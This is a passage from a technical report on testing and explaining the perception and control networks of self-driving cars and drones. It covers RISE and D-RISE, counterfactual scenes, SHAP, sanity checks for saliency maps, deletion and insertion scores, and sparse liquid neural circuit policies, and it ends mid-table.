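Superpixels may not line up with whatever the network uses. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid them by hiding random areas of the image. Their software draws a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7 cells, and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, so that some areas stay bright and others go dark. The network then scores the masked image. After N masks M_1 to M_N, the score of pixel λ is

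S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ_i F(x ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value. In words, a pixel's score is the network's average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

RISE detects redundant cues, but irrelevant regions can also score high, so its scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Suppose each cue in the braking scene is visible half the time, independently of the other. The car brakes fully whenever either cue is visible, so the pedestrian and the crosswalk each score 1. A patch of sky that has no effect on the braking scores 0.75, because at least one cue is visible in three out of four masked images. Only the difference between 1 and 0.75 shows that the cues matter, and with too few masks, random variation can hide it. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another,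 and some of their maps were still noisy.

Assuming each masked image takes 20 milliseconds to process, 4,000 masks take 80 seconds. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 2,400 more frames, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 2.2 kilometres. Processing several masked images at once would help, but the car would have to compute each map 2,400 times faster to keep pace with the camera.

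An object detector needs an extra step, because hiding part of the image may shift a box, change its label or remove it. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) adapt RISE to this case under the name D-RISE. For every masked image, the software searches all the detector's candidate boxes for the one most similar to the target box t. The similarity of a candidate j is

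s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares their class probabilities, and O_j is the detector's estimate of how likely the candidate is to contain any object. Because the factors multiply, a candidate gets a low similarity if either its position or its label is wrong. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight in the saliency map.

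D-RISE can also investigate objects that the detector missed, because its target can be a box that the detector did not report. In one photograph, a detector missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box highlighted the backpack's straps. This suggests that the detector had picked up useful evidence and lost it in a later step. A blank map would have suggested a gap in what the detector had learned. An engineer could use the same test on a pedestrian whom a car failed to detect.

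Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector with a flaw they had planted. They trained the detector on images with a dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes mistakenly detected a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map marked the dot as the cause. With 5,000 masks, a map took about 70 seconds for one detector and 170 seconds for another, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked image. The same runs can be used to explain every box in an image.

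### Inputs the network never saw

Covering part of a road image with a grey patch produces a scene that no camera recorded, and training did not determine how the network should respond to it. A planner might mistake the patch for the back of a lorry and brake. If the patch covered a crosswalk, an engineer would wrongly conclude that the crosswalk had been keeping the car moving, when the patch itself caused the braking.

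Hiding pixels with black masks can also introduce false evidence, as the 2018 RISE study warns. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval piece of an image on a plain background for a balloon. The smooth edges of RISE's masks reduce such effects, but the masks still darken half of the image on average.

Inpainting instead fills the removed part of an image with a plausible background. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied it to a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They replaced seals with ice, water or boats, and also moved seals onto new backgrounds. They measured how often the detection changed and how far the detector's confidence fell, and asked experts whether the edited scenes looked plausible. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring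 and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) shows an example in which replacing the seals with ice removes the detections. The same report shows a detector misclassifying a dark patch of ice as a seal, so a grey patch would have been a poor substitute here.

### Counterfactual road scenes

A counterfactual image shows a similar scene with something changed, so that an engineer can see whether the model's decision changes too. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how Li and colleagues searched for objects whose removal changed a driving model's decision, for example from "Stop" to "Go".

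Researchers at the French car-parts supplier Valeo instead searched for edits that would change the decision. Their method STEEX uses an image generator to alter the appearance of a scene while preserving its layout. Its successor OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, can also move objects. OCTET finds the changes by backpropagation, so unlike LIME or RISE it needs access to the network's gradients. Such edited scenes helped people discover that the turn-right classifier relied on obstacles on the left.

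In the braking example, a search for the most similar scene in which the car does not brake at all would have to remove both the pedestrian and the crosswalk. The edited image would reveal the redundancy that occlusion misses, but showing that either cue alone is enough for full braking would take two more images, each with only one of the cues.

Recent studies remove objects from the input of vision-language-action models, which take images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested Alpamayo 1 on 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Software detected and outlined the objects in each image, and a generative model then removed them one at a time and filled in the background. For each edited image, the team averaged the paths that the model sampled and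 compared this average with the one for the original image:

AD = (1/T) × Σ_t ‖p̄_t(edited) − p̄_t(original)‖

Here p̄_t is the average planned position at step t of T, so AD is the mean distance between the two paths. AD measures how much the object affects the plan, but not whether the plan improves.

Cars had the largest effect in 37.1% of the scenes, people in 22.9% and traffic lights in 19.5%. Cars were also by far the most common objects. An individual bus was more likely to rank first than an individual car (19.1% of appearances compared with 5.0%). Among the 119 traffic lights whose colour the software could identify, removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.229 metres.

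Individual scenes were harder to interpret. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed outranked one stepping into the car's path. The team repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which change the paths the model samples. Fewer than 6% of the objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. With roughly 14 objects per scene, the rankings are probably more consistent than chance, but they are too unstable for an investigator who needs to know what caused one manoeuvre. The averages for classes of objects are more credible.

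Panda and colleagues partly blame redundancy. If a person on a crosswalk and two red lights are all reasons to stop, removing one of them may have little effect on the decision. Realistic editing does not solve this, because the method still removes only one object at a time.

The inputs as a whole were also less realistic than the edits. Alpamayo normally receives several camera views over time, but in this experiment it received a single still image, with all the other cameras blanked out. Larger objects tended to have larger effects, but removing them also meant repainting more of the image, which may itself have contributed to the shift. Repainting an equally large area of empty road would show how much of the shift comes from the editing.

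In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from sequences of frames in every camera view that showed them. For one version of Alpamayo, this took 1,332 outlines of 157 objects. Five people rated three removal tools, and the best averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. After the removals, the models' written reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always match the new reasoning.

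### Perturbation methods on drones

The simplest drone experiment removes a whole sensor. *Air Learning* (2019) did this, without retraining, to a policy that flies using a depth image and measurements of velocity and position. The success rate fell from 84% to 33% without velocity and position, and the depth image mattered most. This gives a global explanation of which sensors the policy depends on, but the policy was never trained with sensors missing, so part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input.

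SHAP can explain individual commands. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Aouf and Song (2020) trained a simulated quadcopter by reinforcement learning to reach a goal 70 metres away while avoiding large stones. The policy received a depth image and six values, including the distance and angle to the goal, and set the drone's forward speed, climb rate and turning rate. The drone reached the goal without a collision about 75% of the time.

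They used Deep SHAP, a faster variant that compares how each neuron responds to the real input and to a reference input, then passes the differences back through the network in a single pass. It does not hide any part of the input, so it works more like relevance propagation than occlusion. Lundberg and Lee derived it as an approximation of Shapley values that treats the features as independent and the network as linear.

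The reference was a view without obstacles at the start of a flight, with the drone stationary and the goal straight ahead. For this reference, the policy still commanded a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The scores therefore explain why a command differs from a gentle right turn, not why it differs from flying straight.

At one moment, the drone slowed down, climbed and turned right, and the scores attributed this to image features that responded to the edges of a stone. Over 20 flights (2,858 time steps), the angle to the goal contributed most to turning, and image features contributed most to forward speed. These patterns are plausible, but He and colleagues admit that some explanations did not make sense. A real drone later flew around a tree to its goal, but that flight tested the controller, not the explanations, and used a network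 that had fewer outputs and was retrained in another simulator.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used SHAP values to detect tampering with a drone's depth images. An attacker can add small, calculated changes to an image that make the drone turn the wrong way. In simulation, such attacks reduced the share of completed runs from 80% to 35%, both measured without an additional obstacle-avoidance aid. The study instead compares the 35% with 97% for normal flights that had the aid on.

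The researchers expected an attack to change which inputs drove the decision, even when the image looked normal. They first computed Deep SHAP values for all 163,840 values in the depth input and trained a network to recognise suspicious patterns in them. The network classified 80% of the inputs correctly, but according to their timing table, each set of SHAP values took 13.33 seconds to compute, while the policy chose an action in about 0.05 seconds. They then computed SHAP values for an inner layer with only 48 outputs, which took 0.019 seconds. A detector that tracked these values over ten time steps was right about 90% of the time.

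The faster version finishes between two decisions, but people can no longer interpret its scores, because they refer to 48 unnamed inner values instead of places in the image. This hardly matters for an automatic alarm. To make the scores more useful to people, Hickling and colleagues added them into one score for the whole depth image and plotted it beside the scores for the distance and bearing to the goal. According to these scores, as the drone passed an obstacle, the bearing pushed it back towards the goal while the image kept it turned away.

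## How can one test whether a saliency map is true to the network?

A saliency method produces a map for any network, even one that has learned nothing. If a car brakes and the map outlines the pedestrian ahead, the outline may reflect what the network computed, or it may do little more than trace the edges in the camera image.

An edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can find outlines without a neural network or any training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the output of an edge detector with saliency maps for an image classifier, and some of the pictures are strikingly similar. Many of the edges also lie on parts of the object that one would expect a classifier to use, so a person looking to confirm that expectation could do so with either picture.

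A saliency map can show the edges of objects even when the network is untrained. For example, a network might slide one small filter with random weights over the image, replace negative responses with 0 and add up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby responses are positive. In a uniform area such as clear sky, these responses are all the same, so every pixel gets the same score. Along the edge of a dark coat, the pattern of positive responses changes and so do the scores, so the coat's outline appears in the map although the network has learned nothing about people.

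### Sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes. The model test replaces the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from output to input, and produces a new map after each step. The data test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains another network until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

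Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the model test. Its maps hardly changed when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The pixel rankings in the old and new maps were also similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the factor x_i − x′_i in the formula. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph, which stays visible even if the gradients are noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps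 with image and text classification* (2021) found that Deep SHAP, the method He and colleagues applied to a drone controller, also responds to random weights.

Some methods fail part of the model test by construction. VisualBackProp ignores PilotNet's fully connected layers, so randomizing their weights would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

Eigen-CAM has a similar weakness, since it extracts the main pattern from one layer's activations regardless of which output is being explained. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compared maps from before and after a network lost its ability to classify. The correlation was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.920 for LayerCAM, and the study concludes that image structure largely determines both maps. *On Thin Ice* used LayerCAM, among other methods, to explain animal detection in aerial images. The correlations come from other kinds of images, so anyone using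 LayerCAM on drone photographs should repeat the check on their own detector.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mostly to the right place, and the map may stay the same without the method being at fault. They built images containing both a digit and a simple shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than similarity scores, but their examples show that the test's result depends on the task. They suspect that the test, done carefully, is too easy to separate good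 methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation check can also reward bad maps. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it resembles no other map, and plain gradients benefit from their speckle in the same way. The check also randomises the network from the output backwards, which leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the sky, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the sky blank both before and after randomisation, yet the check penalises this similarity. In an occlusion test, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the sanity check.

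Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two repairs. One averages the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that speckle counts for less. The other randomises the whole network and avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It calculates

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the entropy of the map's scores, a measure of how widely they spread over different values. A positive result means that the map became more disordered once the network had nothing left to explain.

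Researchers still use the sanity checks but no longer rely on them alone. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the model test as a complementary diagnostic, and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls for at least one sanity check, a measure of faithfulness, and a measure of stability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to detectors.

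Driving papers sometimes cite the 2018 results too broadly. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, argue for a model that produces its own explanations, partly because many saliency maps do not change when weights or labels are randomized. They name Grad-CAM among the methods developers attach to driving networks, but Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests. They ran no sanity check of their own.

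### Deletion and insertion

Sanity checks test whether a map depends on the network at all, but not whether it marks the right places. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores to test this when they introduced RISE. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is right, the output should fall sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion score, one starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. The output should then rise early, so a large area is good.

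In a small example with the braking function, a road image has four equal patches, which contain the pedestrian, the crosswalk, the sky and a building. Removing the pedestrian or crosswalk patch sets the evidence for that object to 0, while removing either of the other two has no effect. The three maps below rank the patches differently, and each list of outputs gives the braking command after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps.

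| Ranking in the map | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Output during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, crosswalk, sky, building | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Pedestrian, sky, building, crosswalk | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Sky, building, pedestrian, crosswalk | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

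In the top row, the output stays at 1 for the first quarter of the image, which adds 0.25 to the deletion area. It then falls from 1 to 0 over the next quarter, which adds 0.125, for a total of 0.375.

The map in the middle row highlights the pedestrian but not the crosswalk. It scores as badly on deletion as the map that ranks the sky and the building first, because the car keeps braking until both the pedestrian and the crosswalk are gone. It scores perfectly on insertion, because one of these cues is enough to make the car brake. Reporting only one score could therefore make the map look useless or flawless, depending on which score was reported.

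Other outputs need small changes to the procedure. For an object detector, Petsiuk and colleagues track the similarity score from D-RISE. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the scores to networks that output a number, such as steering networks. A steering angle is harder to interpret than a class probability, because removing pixels can increase or decrease it.

Both scores also depend on how the tester removes pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists choices that can affect the result: the size of the removed patches, what replaces them and which class the tester scores. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), the two scores ranked methods differently, and insertion tended to favour broad maps. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), which compares networks that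 monitor whether a driver's eyes are open, reports deletion and insertion as diagnostics but does not use them to decide whether a network is fit for use.

### Retraining after removal

A deletion curve may fall because the network lost information or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their photo classifier was right 76.68% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

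In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, researchers remove the pixels that a saliency method scores highest from every training and test image, then train new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the method has found the informative pixels. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat the random ranking, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

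ROAR is an indirect test because the new network is not the one that produced the map. If the pedestrian is missing from every training image, a new braking network can learn to rely on the crosswalk, and its accuracy may not fall even though the original network did use the pedestrian. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and remove pixels in stages, expecting a sharp drop once the last redundant cue is gone. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. They compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, at several levels of removal and with five networks each, which took more than a thousand training runs. Few developers could train a full-size driving model that many times.

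*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which needs no retraining. It also addresses an information leak in ROAR, where a grey hole in the shape of a stop sign still reveals that the image contained one. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it much harder to tell where pixels are missing. On small photographs, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough to skip the retraining. This saves 99% of the computation, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023).

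Both tests can be manipulated. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring finished maps, or spreading their peaks over neighbouring pixels, improved the ROAD results in most comparisons, even though these changes cannot add any information about the network. The method with the best score may therefore just be the one with the smoothest maps.

### Concentrated maps

People find a map easier to read if it marks a few places strongly than if it marks everything a little. Suwal and colleagues, who use ROAD to measure faithfulness in their traffic-sign study, measure concentration separately with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For a map with d scores, take their absolute values and sort them from smallest to largest, φ_(1) to φ_(d). With ‖φ‖₁ as their sum, the index is

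G = 1 − 2 × Σ_k [φ_(k) / ‖φ‖₁] × (d − k + 0.5) / d

If all the scores are equal, G is 0. If one pixel has the entire score, G is 1 − 1/d, which is almost 1 for a full image.

The formula does not involve the network, so it cannot measure faithfulness. In the four-patch road image, a map that gives the pedestrian and the crosswalk 0.5 each has a Gini index of 0.5. A map that puts its whole score on the sky has an index of 0.75, the highest possible with four patches. A faithful map of a network that uses the whole scene, such as one that estimates visibility in fog, should have a low index.

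### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods with two properties, and the limit holds however well a method scores on tests. The first property is completeness, which means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline output. The baseline can be the output for a single input, as in Integrated Gradients, or an average over several inputs. The second is linearity, which means that when the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

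Engineers often use such scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Would the car brake harder if the pedestrian were a little easier to see? A single-feature example shows why the score can't answer this. Let a be the pedestrian evidence, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.8 in the scene, and let the braking command be 0 at the baseline and 0.4 in the scene. Completeness then fixes the pedestrian's score at 0.4. This is compatible with at least three networks:

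- Braking rises steadily, by 0.5 for each unit of evidence. A clearer pedestrian makes the car brake harder.
- Braking rises to 0.4 by a = 0.4 and then stays there. A clearer pedestrian changes nothing.
- Braking rises to 0.8 by a = 0.4 and then falls back. A clearer pedestrian makes the car brake less.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood of the input that the engineer is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with suitable bends outside it, which ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is then a network that has both. An engineer who uses the score to choose between two behaviours therefore has no guarantee of beating a guess:

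specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case rate at which the engineer detects a behaviour that the network has, and 1 − specificity is the worst-case rate of false alarms. The result also applies to groups of features, such as all the pixels of a pedestrian.

Because training might never produce the theorem's worst-case networks, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, whereas driving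 engineers usually ask about whole objects, so these results are weaker evidence for driving than the theorem.

Saliency scores still predict the network's behaviour if the network is linear. The plain gradient is also reliable for a sufficiently small change, because that is what it measures. Integrated Gradients still divides up the difference in the network's output between the scene and the baseline, but the result does not reliably predict the output for slightly different scenes.

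Running the network on the changed inputs also works. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a reasonably smooth network reacts to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% of real reactions detected. At 20 milliseconds per run, that takes nearly seven minutes. A developer could spend that long on a suspicious scene. The same method can answer a single question, such as whether the planner reacts to a pedestrian, by editing the pedestrian out of a recording and running the planner again.

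*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit for features that carry overlapping information. Equally accurate networks may rely on different features, for instance one on the pedestrian and another on the crosswalk. In that case, no ranking of all the features by importance can be both faithful to each network and stable across all of them.

### When maps disagree

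Two methods can disagree about the same frame even when both work correctly. In the full braking scene, the pedestrian's score ranged from 0 with the plain gradient to 1 with RISE, and each score is correct under its method's definition. Disagreement between maps therefore doesn't show which one is wrong, and two maps may agree only because both methods responded to the same edges.

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, used D-RISE and Eigen-CAM to explain the same pedestrian detections, 300 from each of two collections of video from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE had an average deletion area of 0.112 and Eigen-CAM 0.350, where lower is better. In the example frames, D-RISE concentrated on the pedestrian while Eigen-CAM spread over the surroundings. The deletion test favors D-RISE, however, because D-RISE builds its maps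 by blacking out parts of the image and recording the same detection score that the test uses.

The study also exposed a flaw in the deletion score, which depends partly on how confident the detector was to begin with. A curve that starts at 0.3 has less area under it than one that starts at 0.9, even if both fall in the same proportion. For D-RISE on PIE, the area rose from 0.083 for the least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident third. Across all the detections, the correlation between deletion area and the detection's initial strength was 0.76. Because a lower area is supposed to indicate a more faithful map, a developer who ignored this flaw might trust the maps most for the pedestrians that the detector detects least confidently.

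Even among detections of similar strength, D-RISE's areas were 0.034 to 0.048 larger on PIE than on JAAD over the middle range. The detector and the method were the same, so a good score on one set of roads doesn't guarantee the same score on another. Florez-Zela recommends repeating the check wherever the car will operate. The exact areas deserve less weight than the comparisons, because the paper gives the maximum share of pixels removed as 50% in one place and 30% in another.

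This is little evidence for a whole industry, since it comes from one detector, two datasets and two methods. It compares the methods' scores rather than the overlap between their maps, and it doesn't cover planning. There is even less evidence for aerial networks, and much of it, including the LayerCAM result, comes from other kinds of images.

Stability across video frames is also hard to judge, because an accurate map can change sharply when the network's output barely does. Suppose the crosswalk evidence stays at 0.5 while the pedestrian evidence rises from 0.49 to 0.51 between two frames. The braking command rises only from 0.99 to 1, but the plain gradient drops from 1 to 0 and its map goes blank, though it is accurate in both frames. Integrated Gradients, measured from an empty road, moves the pedestrian's score only from 0.49 to about 0.505. An edge detector, which ignores the network,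 would be steadier than either. Florez-Zela's study does not cover stability across frames, because it used every tenth frame of each pedestrian's track and scored each detection separately.

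## Are small, sparse networks easier to explain in cars and drones?

Saliency maps need so much testing partly because a full-size driving network has too many neurons to study one at a time. In a network with only 19 neurons, an engineer can record each one during a drive and compare its activity with the road. Some researchers have therefore tried to make steering networks sparse enough to interpret directly, with few neurons or few connections. They either design the network that way or prune it by removing connections that seem unimportant.

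The best-known sparse designs for steering use liquid networks, small recurrent networks whose neurons follow differential equations. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one camera frame to the next, so its output can depend on earlier frames.

### A neuron with a variable time constant

Each neuron i in a liquid network has a state x_i, a number that changes continuously. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, write its rate of change as

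dx_i/dt = g_i × (e_i − x_i) + Σ_j g_ji × S(a_ji y_j + b_ji) × (e_ji − x_i)

The first term is a leak that pulls the state back to a resting value e_i with strength g_i. Each term in the sum is a synapse, a connection from an input or another neuron whose value is y_j. The curve S rises from 0 to 1 and sets how far the synapse opens. An open synapse pulls the state towards its target e_ji with a strength of at most g_ji.

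Collecting everything that multiplies x_i gives the neuron's time constant:

τ_i = 1 / [g_i + Σ_j g_ji × S(a_ji y_j + b_ji)]

If the inputs stay constant, the neuron moves about 63% of the way to its new value in one time constant. The time constant τ_i depends on the inputs because S does, which is why the networks are called liquid.

For example, suppose a neuron has a leak of strength 1 towards 0 and one synapse of strength 4 with a target of 1, which opens when the road bends. On a straight road the synapse is closed, the state rests at 0 and the time constant is 1 second. In a sharp bend the synapse opens fully, the state moves towards 0.8 and the time constant shrinks to 0.2 seconds. After 0.1 seconds the state has reached 0.31, while a neuron also moving towards 0.8 but with a fixed time constant of 1 second would have reached only 0.08.

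Older continuous-time recurrent networks, or CT-RNNs, have fixed time constants. Farsang and colleagues show that CT-RNN equations correspond to electrical synapses, whereas the liquid equations correspond to chemical ones. An engineer can plot a liquid neuron's state and response speed over a drive.

### Wiring modelled on a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses, and biologists know what many of its circuits do. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) reused the circuit that makes the worm crawl forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. They kept the wiring and tuned the neurons and synapses by random search for new tasks, such as balancing a pole or parking a small wheeled robot.

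Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, tested whether the worm's wiring mattered by comparing it with ten randomly wired circuits with the same 11 neurons and 28 synapses. The worm's circuit averaged 866 points at pole balancing, compared with 138 for the random circuits, although scores varied widely between runs. It also did better on two other simulated tasks.

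The parking robot's circuit received a start signal, the robot's position (two numbers) and its heading, and set the robot's speed and turning rate. An engineer could follow a turn from the heading input through a few neurons to the turning-rate output. Hasani and colleagues also calculated how strongly each neuron pushed the output up or down during each phase of a task.

Later networks of this kind, called neural circuit policies, keep the worm's general layout but not a specific circuit. They have four layers: sensory neurons receive the inputs, interneurons pass the signals on to command neurons, and motor neurons produce the output. The command neurons also connect to one another, which gives the network a memory. A common version for steering has 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, for a total of 19 excluding the sensory layer. In Farsang and colleagues' version,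 these 19 neurons have 444 synapses, compared with 1,577 when fully connected.

### The 2020 lane-keeping study

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used a small, sparse network to keep a car in its lane. Convolutional layers reduced each camera image to 32 numbers, and 19 control neurons with 253 synapses turned those numbers into a steering command. The network learned by imitating a human driver.

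The neural circuit policy was compared with three other networks: a convolutional network adapted from an early NVIDIA steering network, a CT-RNN, and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with learned gates that store and erase information. The CT-RNN and the LSTM had 64 neurons each. According to Yuan (2020), a reporter for the technology site Synced, the complete neural circuit policy was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network. Its control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN.

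The team let each network steer a car on a private track without lane markings, then added random noise to the camera images at three strengths. The LSTM had predicted human steering best on recorded drives but did not drive properly once noise was added. The neural circuit policy handled the noise better than the other three networks.

To interpret single neurons, the researchers recorded the network's inner states and drew a map of the route for each neuron, coloured by the neuron's output at each point. They made a second set of maps for the time constants. A neuron whose colour changes in every left-hand bend is probably related to turning left. They also plotted neurons against the steering command, which is manageable for 13 neurons but much harder for the LSTM's 64.

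In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that in small, sparse networks "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that larger models cannot be interpreted this well. He adds that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon. *New deep learning models*, a press release from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), also presents such networks as an interpretable alternative to black-box systems.

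### From the camera to the control neurons

The claim about every cell applies only to the last stage of the network. The parking robot's neurons received named quantities, but the car's neurons receive 32 unnamed numbers that the convolutional layers learned to produce. An engineer might find that a command neuron changed because input 12 rose, without knowing what on the road caused the rise. If the convolutional layers mistake a shadow for the edge of the road, the control neurons may respond exactly as they would to a real edge, so their activity would look normal while the car steered off course.

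The evidence about the curbside and the horizon comes from VisualBackProp, a post-hoc method that uses only the convolutional layers, so it cannot show how the 19 neurons process information about the curbside.

The maps partly reflect the control network, because training adjusts the convolutional layers through it. Farsang and colleagues trained the same convolutional layers with several control networks and got different maps. With sparse control networks, the maps concentrated on the road in summer and on its edges in winter. With densely connected ones, they also highlighted irrelevant surroundings. This suggests that sparse wiring helps the convolutional layers detect the road, but it does not explain any particular steering command.

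The route maps show when a neuron is active, which may differ from what it contributes to the steering. A neuron's activity could change at every bend yet have almost no influence on the motor neuron. An engineer can test this by holding the neuron at a fixed value and recording how the steering changes.

Small networks have a real advantage for such interventions. The 18 neurons other than the motor neuron can be active or silenced in 262,144 combinations. At one millisecond per run, testing them all for one frame would take less than four and a half minutes, so an engineer could compute exact Shapley values for the neurons, which is infeasible for the patches of an image. Because the network has memory, silencing a neuron also changes later states, so the engineer has to decide how far back to begin.

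A neural circuit policy thus meets half the definition of a built-in explanation. Every steering command passes through the 19 neurons, but the designers did not decide what each neuron should represent. Engineers have to work that out after training, using post-hoc methods.

### Neurons that follow the road

The neural circuit policy in the 2020 study had fewer neurons than the other recurrent networks, sparser wiring and a different type of neuron. Farsang and colleagues separated these factors by training five networks on recordings of human driving in summer and winter, then testing them in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded drives.

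They measured readability as the correlation between a neuron's activity and the curvature of the road. They averaged the absolute value of this correlation over all the neurons in a network, so the result lies between 0 and 1. They also counted how often each network left the road in 125 runs per season. The crash rates below are for the stronger of two levels of camera noise.

| Network | Correlation with the road (summer, winter) | Crash rate with strong noise (summer, winter) |
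|---|---|---|
| Liquid, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.662, 0.636 | 11%, 1% |
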